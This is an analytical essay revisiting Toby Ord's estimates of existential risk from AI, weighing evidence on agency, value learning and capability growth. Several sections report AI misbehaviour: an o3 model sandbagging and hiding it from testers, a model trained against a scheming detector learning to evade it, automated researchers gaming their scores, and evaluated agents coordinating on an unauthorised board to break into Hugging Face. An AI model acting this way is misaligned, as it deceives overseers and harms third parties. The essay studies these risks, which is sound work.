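Ord does not appear to have published a newer figure for AI. In July 2026 he said that even a 1% chance of extinction would amount to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. He was arguing that a risk far smaller than his own estimate would justify much more effort, not revising that estimate to 1%.

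In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. Unlike the question behind the 5% that Ord cited in 2020, this one did not ask respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence had arrived, so the new figure is comparable to Ord's total. If the typical respondent thinks AGI is nearly certain, a total of 10% implies a risk conditional on AGI of just over 10%, close to the bottom of the table's last column.

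The doubling may overstate how much opinion changed. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their answers. When the survey team combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so a slightly different group could have produced a lower median. The mean was about 18%, and about a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%.

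### What rounding hides

The higher chance of AGI also shows how much could change behind Ord's rounded figures, which he left alone in 2024.

If Ord rounds to the nearest factor of ten, any risk from about 3.2% to 32% becomes one in ten. With a 90% chance of AGI, the existential risk if AGI is developed could then be from about 3.5% to 35% without changing his published estimate. At the low end, AGI would be much safer than he thought in 2020, and at the high end much more dangerous.

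On the finer scale of one in thirty, one in ten and one in three, estimates up to about 18.3% round to one in ten. If AGI has a 90% chance and the conditional risk is still 20%, the total risk is 18%, which only just rounds to one in ten. Ord could therefore consider AGI almost twice as likely as before, change nothing else, and publish the same figure. If the chance of AGI rose above about 91%, the published figure would become one in three, even though the underlying estimate had hardly changed.

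So the unchanged figure is weak evidence that Ord thinks AGI has become safer. Raising the AI figure from 10% to 18% would also raise his estimate of total existential risk from one in six to almost one in four, if the other risks stay the same and are independent of AI.

### Whether AGI is more dangerous if it comes early

The arithmetic so far uses a single conditional risk for the whole century. That is probably wrong, since a world that builds AGI in 2029 would have much less time to prepare than one that builds it in 2090.

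Ord thinks people would be least prepared if AGI arrived early, because research fields, institutions and treaties take years to build. If transformative AI arrived by 2028, he would bet on something like a laboratory recklessly setting off a cycle of self-improvement. He also believes that the US and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, partly because gradual progress would let leaders see a danger they now have to imagine. Very early AGI would arrive before they could reach such an agreement.

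A longer wait has its own dangers. Ord mentions that by 2035 export controls might have led China to build a strong chip industry of its own, and that an invasion of Taiwan could cut the West off from its largest source of chips. People who had warned about AI for years might have lost influence because nothing dramatic had happened. He also considers it extraordinarily lucky that today's systems do much of their reasoning in readable human language, and later ones may not. These points make it less certain that late AGI would be safer, but they don't seem strong enough to reverse the presumption that time to prepare helps.

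On Ord's dates, the total risk depends heavily on the early years. He gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2038. If the conditional risk in that period is one in five, it contributes 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, which is the whole of his original estimate. AI arriving between 2038 and 2120, which has a probability of about 40%, would then have to carry no risk for the total to stay at one in ten. If that later AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, it adds 2%, and the conditional risk before 2038 has to be 16% or lower. If the risk is 25% for early AI and 10% for late AI, the total is about 16.5%.

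Some people in the AI industry put the near-term risk at one in ten or higher. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, estimates a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. Extinction is a narrower outcome than the existential catastrophe in Ord's estimate, and Hubinger's estimate covers a tenth of the time.

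Hubinger may disagree with Ord about the dates, the danger or both. Ord's numbers imply roughly a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2036. To reach Hubinger's estimate, someone who accepted that figure would have to put the risk of extinction above 25% if transformative AI arrives by then. Someone certain that it will arrive by then would need a risk of only a little over 10%.

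## Whether language-model systems are agents, and whether they care about human values

If somebody is almost certain to build AGI this century, the total risk stays near one in ten only if AGI is much less dangerous than Ord thought in 2020. His main reasons for hope in 2024 were that language models are not agents by default and that they learn a lot about human values from text. Both reasons were about the systems of that time, and companies have since changed how they train models.

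### How a text predictor becomes an agent

In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Ord explained the change. A language model starts with pre-training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in its neural network, until the model predicts human text well. Recent models have trained on about ten trillion words. Ord said that early systems such as GPT-3 did not have goals in the way an agent does, and could produce a persuasive speech without trying to persuade anyone.

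A developer can turn such a model into a simple chatbot by laying out the text as a script with parts for a person and an AI, and having the model predict the AI's next line. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI added a training stage in which people compared possible replies, and reinforcement learning made the kind they preferred more likely. A text predictor might answer a rude user with an insult, because people often do. After the extra training it avoids this, because insults were penalized. Ord thought this training gave the model some agency, but that it was still thinking only "one move ahead", about what to say next.

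Companies then returned to the full reinforcement learning used earlier to train game-playing systems. They give a model long problems in programming or mathematics, where a computer can check the result, and let it take many steps and use tools. The reward depends on whether the whole sequence of steps succeeds, as it did when AlphaZero learned to win at chess. Ord said that models now often discuss how someone will assess them in their written reasoning. He compared them to a clever school student who wants high marks and tries to guess what the examiner would like to hear. He said the systems had become "more like agents again", which he found "quite sad" because they might be optimising against people.

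A system can have goals in this sense without feeling anything. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the weights. A chess program trained this way begins with random moves, and the kinds of move that lead to wins become more common, until it protects its pieces and disguises its attacks. Keeping its queen is an instrumental goal of the kind Ord described in 2020, and nobody gave the program that goal separately.

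The goal a system learns may also differ from the one its designers intended. Ord recalled an Atari-playing agent that kept hopping back and forth across the edge of the screen, which brought up a new map each time, until a prize appeared nearby. This earned more points per minute than playing the game properly.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that, even before reinforcement learning, a model may pick up human goals from the text it imitates, including the instinct for self-preservation. Ordinary human failings could be dangerous in a system that runs many copies of itself and passes information between them much faster than people can. If they are right, Ord was a little too optimistic about pre-training in 2024. But a character that a model imitates tends to last only as long as the text calls for it. Training on long tasks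 can make a habit useful in many situations, so it is probably a more important source of agency than imitation.

These new agents are still unlike the ones Ord feared in 2020, because they are first trained on human text and do much of their reasoning in something close to plain English. Ord called this "an absolute gift". Agents are less dangerous when people can read their plans, which partly offsets the added risk from AI systems becoming agents again.

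### What is left of the non-agent route

In 2024 Ord hoped that an AGI that was not an agent could help make agents safe. Bengio's group has been trying to design such a system, which it calls Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues want it to help human scientists, to check the actions that AI agents propose, and, much as Ord hoped, to help researchers build superintelligent AI more safely.

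Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events. A forecast that a candidate will win an election may help the candidate win, so a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to make forecasts that come true because it made them. One remedy in the 2025 proposal is to have the system predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on anything else.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put the idea in mathematical form. The predictor should satisfy

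Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here Q is the predictor's estimate of the probability that a statement y is true in a context x. P is the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from fixed prior beliefs and updating on a fixed dataset, D. The formula does not include the consequences of somebody using the answer, and training never rewards the predictor for them.

The data also separate claims from facts. A sentence in a newspaper is recorded as a claim that a particular writer made on a particular date, and the predictor has to explain why the writer made it. Bengio and colleagues hope that the predictor will learn about human goals in this way without adopting them. Separate code, which people can inspect, handles any actions. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the probability of a specified harm too far above what it would be with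 no answer.

The obvious danger is that the predictor underestimates harm and the guardrail lets bad answers through. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster, such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among all possible predictors and that nothing in the training favours them. Suppose, for example, that a harmful plan needs the predictor to make the same kind of mistake on twenty questions, and each mistake has an independent 10% chance. The plan then has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of working. A system with the goal of making the plan succeed would make all twenty mistakes together, so the argument depends on training not having produced such a system.

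The proof depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are. Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion of ordinary text into claims and facts must achieve, but don't provide an algorithm for it. Their result also doesn't cover errors caused by a lack of data or computing power. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, describes the experiments that would test the assumptions as proposals in its press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

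*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the project hasn't thought through what would follow from success, and would run into the same kind of alignment failures as agents. That seems too pessimistic about the predictor on its own, if the assumptions hold, but it is a serious objection to what people might build around the predictor. Anyone could make an agent by repeatedly asking the predictor which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out each answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent this, and LawZero says its current research includes agentic extensions. Ord's old condition, that nobody turns the system into an agent, therefore applies again.

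A truthful predictor could also help terrorists make a pathogen, as Ord feared language models might. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument.

The non-agent route is still possible in principle, but Ord's version needed a powerful non-agent to arrive before capable agents. By the autumn of 2026, companies were selling capable agents, while Scientist AI was a design supported by a mathematical argument. Its most likely use in the near future is to check what agents propose to do. That could reduce the danger from agents, but it is less ambitious than doing without them until they are safe.

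### Knowing what people value

How much a model's knowledge of human values matters depends on what the original problem was, and people who worked on it for years disagree about that.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models had answered an old worry that an AI would do what it was told while ignoring everything else people care about. He thought researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should become more optimistic. Yudkowsky had illustrated the worry with a genie who is asked to move someone's mother further from the centre of a burning building and throws her out of it. Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because Mickey told it only to fill a cauldron, and he called this a "pretty realistic" fictional picture of AI.

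Barnett called the underlying task value identification, which means producing an explicit function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones well enough for a machine to pursue the good ones safely. He thought GPT-4 was on its way to doing this about as well as an ordinary person. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant, even when that differed from what they literally said. He distinguished this from merely understanding human values. An AI that only understood them might lie about them or stay silent, whereas people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was bad and use the answer.

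The reply was that the worry had always been about motives. Soares recalled that people had expected an AI to read Wikipedia, look at some humans and work out what they valued, and had thought the hard part was "making it care". Barnett agreed that they had never expected an AI to lack this understanding, and that GPT-4's answers did not prove that it cared about human values. But he denied that they had thought making it care was the only hard part. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett seems right about the history, judging by the passages he quotes.

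His argument also applies to Ord, whose 2020 chapter emphasised how hard it is to write human values down or infer them from behaviour. Both are now much easier, so the one-in-five conditional risk should come down somewhat, unless getting a machine to act on those values is so hard that the difficulty of specifying them barely affects the risk.

A language model that judges ordinary plans well may still be a poor target for a powerful agent to optimize. Suppose the model wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000. A person who asks about a few plans will probably never see a mistake, but an agent that searches through a million bad plans for one the model will approve can expect to find about a hundred. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that a system with more computing power for planning can better exploit a small ambiguity in its safety instructions. Barnett's evidence is about how models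 respond to people, who seldom search for errors on the scale that such an agent could.

There is also a case for optimism about motives. A con artist can understand his victims very well without caring about them. Knowing and caring are harder to separate in a chatbot that works by predicting what a helpful assistant would write, because better predictions also make its behaviour more helpful. People may acquire morals partly in this way, by learning how others will react to what they do and letting those expectations guide them.

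A language model can learn what people consider harmful and still do it, because prediction is no longer the only thing shaping its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mention AI systems that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic. The training data must have included plenty of text that treats this as harmful. Bengio and colleagues describe sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, as a present-day example of misalignment that can validate dangerous beliefs in vulnerable people. They think that rewarding a model for pleasing the people who rate its answers makes it more likely to steer people than to answer honestly.

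### Whether training can make a model care

Nobody can yet determine what a model cares about by examining its internals. Researchers have instead run several experiments to test whether human values still guide a model's behaviour when it would be rewarded for acting against them, or when it thinks nobody is watching.

Scheming is the technical term for a system deceiving its user about a goal that it knows differs from the user's. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of OpenAI's o3 model in which the testers could read reasoning hidden from ordinary users. According to Ord, the model often reasoned that it was being tested and that the testers were pretending they couldn't read its thoughts. In some cases they told it that OpenAI would not deploy it if it did too well on a certain task, because the ability might be dangerous. The model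 then did badly on purpose, and its reasoning included the need to hide this. It evidently knew what the testers wanted to find out. But they had also given it a reason to deceive them, so the result shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often one would in ordinary use.

In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord also described an experiment in which OpenAI built a detector for scheming and used it to train a model to stop. By the end of the training the detector found nothing, because the model had learned to scheme without getting caught. OpenAI has said that it won't train its models to make their reasoning look better, because the reasoning would then no longer be an accurate record.

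The result is awkward for Belrose and Pope, who thought that a system could hardly hide anything from gradient descent. They could reply that the algorithm did what OpenAI set it to do, since escaping the detector counted as success. That is true, but developers cannot measure motive directly and must always train against some outward sign of it. Image-recognition systems have a similar problem without any deceit. People usually photograph dogs from above, and Ord explained that it may be easier for a system to detect that angle from the lines of the room than to recognise the dog. The system can then do well on the test pictures without having learned what its designers wanted.

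*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, which tested how firmly good behaviour is fixed. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on a single task, writing computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, whereas the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, against 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice.

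The researchers found the same effect in other models, including one from Alibaba, and Nature Asia reports that nobody yet knows how it spreads from one task to another. The 20% comes from questions that the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use. Still, training on one kind of bad work caused a large change. A company that accidentally rewarded cheating during long coding tasks might produce a similar effect.

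The finding is less bleak in light of the team's earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, which found that the effect disappeared if the training examples gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to change the model's wider behaviour. The change seems to have depended on what the examples implied about whoever was writing the code. If a model connects different kinds of bad conduct in this way, it may also connect different kinds of good conduct, and training on a few of them could encourage others that the training data doesn't cover.

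*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for that more hopeful possibility. The study tested whether AI agents could do alignment research. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each kind in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on the target model for about 30 minutes, and shared their results.

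Chen and colleagues scored a method on each safety test by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five tests. If a method closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its overall score would be zero, so an agent couldn't do well by concentrating on an easy test. The researchers threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

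The best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen, and mostly held up in longer conversations in which an auditing program tried to provoke bad behaviour. The gains remained when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. These results are hard to explain if the models had only learned tricks for particular tests.

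Chen and colleagues also collected proposals from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, after about six hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150. In a separate trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. That version had already received some training relevant to alignment. It scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

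Much of the study concerned small models, with two to seven billion weights, and failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters a great deal here because such training has been turning language models back into agents. The team also warns that more serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make experiments much slower.

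Monitors caught the automated researchers cheating to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. Most of the attempts involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier result. Some involved copying the format of the tests into the training data, and others involved trying to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

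Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why success in fixing measurable failures may not carry over to the rest of alignment. Some research questions are too vague for anyone to check the answers reliably. AI systems doing the research could then make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and a laboratory could be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't. This could happen even if the systems weren't trying to sabotage the work. Whether a model cares about people, or has only learned how a caring model would respond, is one of these hard-to-check questions.

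### The Hugging Face break-in

An unplanned test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR published a brief independent investigation in August, reporting that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

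METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less interested in stealing the answers. They resemble the student in Ord's interview who tries to find out what the examiner wants, except that there were several hundred of them and they could enter another company's computers. METR's account gives no sign that the agents wanted power over people. The incident is closer to the 2020 argument in another respect, because an ordinary aim led to a harmful intermediate step without the agents needing any desire to harm Hugging Face.

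The case is less general than it looks because OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at breaking into computers. What they were allowed to do was therefore much closer to what was forbidden than it would be for an agent booking a holiday. About 500 agents did not join the attack. It would be encouraging if they had recognised it as wrong, but we can't tell from METR's headline numbers whether they did, and some may have been working on something else.

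The incident is still strong evidence that leading systems can act as agents and can begin to coordinate without a human plan. It is also evidence about whether they care about human values, because models trained on a large part of human writing must know that breaking into a company is wrong, and hundreds of them did it anyway. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

Anthropic judged its own recent model more favourably, giving Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, a "low" rating for misalignment. Anthropic knows the model better than outsiders do, but it also sells it. In July the company had disclosed that three of its other models had breached real organisations during badly configured evaluations. Those incidents don't refute the rating for a later model, but they do show that such behaviour was not limited to OpenAI's models.

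Ord welcomed language models' lack of agency in 2024, but it now lowers the risk very little because the leading companies build agents. For a few years people had useful systems that pursued no long-term goals, and research into non-agents continues. People can read the reasoning of the companies' agents, which is an advantage, but developers could easily make it unreadable.

Training on human values still helps, as Ord said, though less than his phrase "tremendously helpful" suggests. Developers can now tell a model what they want in ordinary language, and a modest amount of training can make it behave better in new situations. But a small amount of bad training can make the same models misbehave in many kinds of situations, and hundreds of agents ignored information they had when something else seemed useful.

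With a 90% chance of AGI, the total risk stays at about one in ten only if good news has halved the chance of catastrophe once AGI exists, from 20% to 10%. Suppose that halving rested equally on language models' lack of agency and their knowledge of human values. Removing the part for agency would raise the conditional risk to roughly 15% and the total to about 13.5%. To bring the total back to about 10%, the evidence about values would have to justify the whole halving by itself, and the experiments so far don't seem strong enough for that.

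## Whether training on human text holds AI near the human level

Ord's other hopeful point about language models in 2024 was that their ability might plateau near the human level. He argued this from how the systems learn, and there are now more than two and a half years of results to compare with his argument.

### Why text teaches faster than winning

A program that learns Go by playing against itself gets only one result from each game, a win or a loss, which is at most one bit of information. A language model gets far more, because it predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training compares each prediction with what the writer wrote.

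The answer to a yes-or-no question carries a full bit only if both answers were equally likely. If a system succeeds with probability p, the average information in learning the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information when the system succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.08 bits at 1%. A system that almost always fails therefore learns very little from each attempt.

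Ord estimated the size of the gap in his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025). GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. Each token provides less information as the model gets better at predicting it, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. As a check, he estimated that GPT-4's weights could store about 3 × 10¹³ bits and that it trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

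Suppose one copy of a model reads 10,000 tokens of text, or roughly 7,500 words. At 3 bits per token, it can learn up to 30,000 bits. Another copy writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning about a mathematics problem and then finds out whether its answer was right, which can teach it at most one bit.

| Training | Tokens before each result | Most the result can teach | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, late in pre-training | 1 | about 3 bits | 3 |
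| Reinforcement learning on a hard mathematics problem | 10,000 | 1 bit | 0.0001 |
| Reinforcement learning on a long software task | 1,000,000 | 1 bit | 0.000001 |

The lengths in the table are realistic. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem in a mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord guessed that OpenAI's o3 might write a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour and a half.

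He said that these figures are upper limits. A grader can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit, and one bit about whether a plan worked may be worth more than thousands of bits about the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Even so, a gap of around a million is large enough to explain why language models became general so much faster than game-playing systems.

The faster method also trains a model to match humans, because a perfect score means writing as people do. Ord said in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* that this pulls a model towards the human level rather than "upwards towards infinity". In his Oxford essay, he compares this to the way a poor country grows quickly by copying richer ones, then slows down when it has nothing left to copy.

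### Whether prediction has a human ceiling

Predicting what people write can be much harder than writing it, which weakens the theory that training on human text holds AI near the human level. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) gave the example of a web page that prints a hash followed by the text it came from. A hash is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text and practically impossible to reverse. The person who made the page only had to compute the hash, but a model reading from left to right would have to reverse it to predict the text. Similarly, a scientist writing up an experiment only has to report the result, but a perfect predictor would have to know it in advance.

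Yudkowsky is right that nothing about the task stops a predictor from becoming cleverer than the people it predicts. Ord's point about perfect scores is that the model's writing would still look human, which shows little about the ability needed to produce it. But no real model is anywhere near a perfect score. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a reply, using a variant of rock, paper, scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores it and plays at random still wins a third of the time, so the difficulty of perfect play doesn't show how good that player is.

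Christiano thought it was more useful to ask where a model's ability comes from. A model might understand the world and use that understanding to predict people, or it might reach correct conclusions by copying the steps of human reasoning. The second kind is more likely to stall when the human examples run out. Christiano expected AI to transform the world long before its predictions were close to perfect, so he considered the source of its ability a question for experiments. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, added that a model with limited computing power would waste it on predicting people's random mistakes.

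Another reader, titotal, imagined a future GPT trained on every human chess game and no computer games. It might model Magnus Carlsen's play very well, titotal argued, but the chess program Stockfish would still beat it easily, because Stockfish is designed to win, while the GPT is trained to imitate human play.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict moves from records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They proved that a model can do this through low-temperature sampling, which means choosing its most probable option more often than that option occurs in the data. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one.

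For example, if 60% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly between four different mistakes, a model that copies those proportions plays the best move 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature to one half raises that to 90%, and lowering it to one quarter raises it to 99.7%. Favouring the most popular move removes most of the mistakes because more players choose the best move than any one mistake.

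Lowering the temperature works only when people make different mistakes. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, a low temperature makes the model fall for it almost every time. The model also won't find a move that nobody in the data has thought of. Zhang and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with titotal's prediction, because a model can outplay everyone it learned from and still lose to Stockfish.

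Ord suggested that language models could exceed human level at some tasks. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* he described asking one to explain a topic in 26 words that begin with the letters of the alphabet in order. Some models could do this brilliantly without revising, and he doubted that Oscar Wilde could have matched them at a dinner party. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) had already listed the point that human performance is not an upper bound on the performance of language models. The reader who told Ord in 2024 that the evidence for a plateau was weak agreed that there was something special about the human level, since the training data come from there, but doubted that ability would therefore level off. Quick experiments in particular subjects could test whether it does.

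### What the measurements show

The largest rise has been in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

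The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch corrected the test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. This makes little difference to the comparison, because even if 42% of the old Tier 4 had been impossible to solve, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so it rose by roughly 9, then 12, then 16 points a year. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Ord had suggested that progress might slow when models reached the human range, but it sped up.

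METR's measurements of software tasks give the same impression. GPT-4 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. For GPT-5 the figure was 3 hours 34 minutes, and for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it was about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks are too short to give reliable results beyond that. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this task length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the overall rise.

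These results are weaker evidence about what happens above the human level than they first appear. METR measures its tasks by how long people take to do them, so people can do all of them. FrontierMath's problems came from mathematicians who knew the answers. A model could match people on both tests without surpassing the best human in any subject, though no single mathematician could answer problems from so many fields. Once a score reaches 100%, it also cannot show whether ability is still rising.

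Open problems are a better test, because the system has no known solution to copy. By July 2026 an AI system had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which mathematicians had not managed to settle, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ord found this impressive because the disproof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of his interview that month with Rob Wiblin.

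Working programmers noticed the change too. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Karpathy's change of mind is weak evidence because he is only one person, but it doesn't depend on a benchmark.

AI has therefore not plateaued at the human level in mathematics or programming, and the broad measures show no slowdown up to September 2026.

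### What reinforcement learning contributed

In November 2025 Ord said that reinforcement learning, which had made language models more like agents, was also helping them get past the human level in coding and mathematics. He had thought in 2024 that new training of this kind might be needed for that.

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can improve a model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models got one attempt at each problem, and then many. Ordinary reinforcement learning often raised the success rate on the first attempt, but over many attempts the trained model solved no more problems than the original, and sometimes fewer.

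An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, which gives it an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training rewards those rare successes, and the model may then solve the problem on its first attempt 60% of the time. If the model never solves a problem, it gets no reward to learn from. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The 2026 paper argues that a curriculum, which controls what the model practises on and when, can take it beyond what it could already do occasionally.

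A model within this boundary could still beat any person at many tasks by reliably producing the best of its thousand attempts, even if training had added no new ideas. The boundary applies only to training on the model's own attempts, and companies can also improve the original model.

Ord's other reason to expect a slowdown is the amount of computing power that reinforcement learning requires. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he used OpenAI's charts of results on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. A model's score rose from about 20% to 80% when it could use 100 times as much computing power to think about each question, but only from about 33% to 66% when its reinforcement learning used 100 times as much. Ord calculated that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much for the full rise from 20% to 80%. He then estimated how much it would need to match the jump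 from one GPT generation to the next.

| Where the extra computing power goes | To rise from 20% to 80% on AIME | To match one GPT generation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | (no estimate) | 100 times |
| Thinking longer about each question | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because companies had started with so little of it. Ord estimated in October 2025 that they had already increased it by a factor of about a million while at most doubling the total cost of training. By then, some were using about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If each uses 1 unit, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. Ord thought one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning but would be "the end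 of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord had little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The data were thin, since he had to read much of his estimate off charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers. Ord could also be right about the cost of one method but wrong to expect progress to slow, because developers don't need a million times as much of the same training if they keep finding cheaper ways to get the same result.

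Epoch's index rose faster in the year after Ord's essay than it ever had before. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it doesn't refute Ord's forecast, because he had allowed for another jump. Companies don't publish enough to show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, longer thinking or better pre-training.

### Where nobody can check the answer

Ord's case is stronger outside mathematics and programming, because in other fields a computer can seldom check the answers that training is meant to reward. *SARL* (2026) calls this a "bottleneck of verifiability".

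Ord also suspects that learning so little from each attempt makes a model narrower. DeepMind had hoped its Atari system would apply what it learned from one game to the next, but learning one game usually interfered with learning another. DeepMind's superhuman Go system couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pre-training, by contrast, taught models thousands of subjects at once, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 turned out to have abilities OpenAI hadn't known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning, and thinks higher scores on the benchmarks companies aim at will mean less than they used to.

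Epoch's index can't show whether training on human text holds AI near the human level. Benchmarks need answers that somebody can score, so they tend to measure the kind of work that is easiest to train for. A system could score far above human level on the index and be no better than last year's systems at judging a business partner.

A little direct evidence comes from research, where the hard part is often deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. The agents failed at the part of the work that no program could check, though two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

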